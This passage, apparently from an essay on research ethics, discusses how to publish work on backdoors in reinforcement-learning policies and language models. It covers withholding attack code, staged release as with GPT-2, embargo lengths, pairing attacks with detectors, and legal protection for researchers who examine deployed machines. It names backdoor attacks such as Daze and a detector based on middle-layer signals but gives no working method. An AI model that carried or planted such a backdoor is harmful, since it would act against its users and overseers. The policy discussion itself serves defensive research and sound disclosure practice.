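These agents are easier to misuse than an RL backdoor, because anyone who downloads one can immediately use it against a stranger's network. Happe and Cito's review still suggests a useful test for RL papers. By that test, Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge misuse and advise defenders to use simulators they can inspect, which is more specific than a general call for further research.

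Security conferences have begun to set ethics rules for papers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security asks authors to weigh harms against benefits and to either describe how they reduced the harms or list those that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because a team can satisfy most of them by documenting a danger without reducing it.

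### Middle courses

Researchers can publish an RL backdoor attack without releasing the code, but this would stop few capable attackers. Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as easy to implement, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild it from the paper. Withholding the code would do more to stop someone with access but limited skill, such as the contractor in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

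Defenders can test a detector without attack code by running it on policies that already contain backdoors, as the TrojAI teams did. A public body could share a large collection of such policies with vetted researchers and manufacturers, so they could compare defences without each building the attacks. The vetting would need to be careful, because a malicious insider at a robotics company could also apply.

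Staged release gives defenders time. OpenAI tried this in 2019 when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that success by people with AI training does not prove that every potential attacker could do the same.

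For RL backdoors, the larger problem is how long to delay publication. A delay helps only if someone uses it to build a defence, and the 60 to 90 days common in software security is far too short because the first RL defences took three years. A three-year embargo would be hard to enforce, and other researchers could discover the same attack in the meantime. A short delay would make more sense when a particular simulator maker or robot company can use the time to respond to the attack.

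Publishing a defence alongside the attack would help makers most, provided the defence works. Le Mercier and colleagues developed a defence from their attack research. They found that the attack's strength closely tracked unusual signals in the model's middle layers, and in follow-up work they used those signals to build a detector. It scored 99.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, though only in tests on job applicants' CVs. They released the attack code under the MIT licence and said they intended it for defensive research, but the licence lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose.

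A requirement to include a defence could also do harm. Researchers who found a serious problem with no known solution, as with Daze, would have to stay silent or add a weak defence to get published. A published detector gives attackers something to practise against. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a system that generates fake news articles. Once its developers had removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Publishing a rule for checking suppliers carries less of this risk, because knowing the rule does not help an attacker much if the company enforces it.

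Legal protection would help researchers find out whether deployed machines contain backdoors. Researchers who train their own policies rarely need it, but someone who extracts a policy from a car or robot may face a lawsuit, as the researchers who examined Newag's trains did. In its 2022 guidelines, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues point out that this is policy rather than law, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. An exemption from US copyright law has let researchers bypass software locks on cars since 2016, but officials review it every three years.

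A stronger law could protect researchers from both prosecution and civil claims if they test machines they own, avoid endangering anyone and warn the maker before publishing. Researchers who find a backdoor should also be free to go to a regulator first, because the maker may have planted it.
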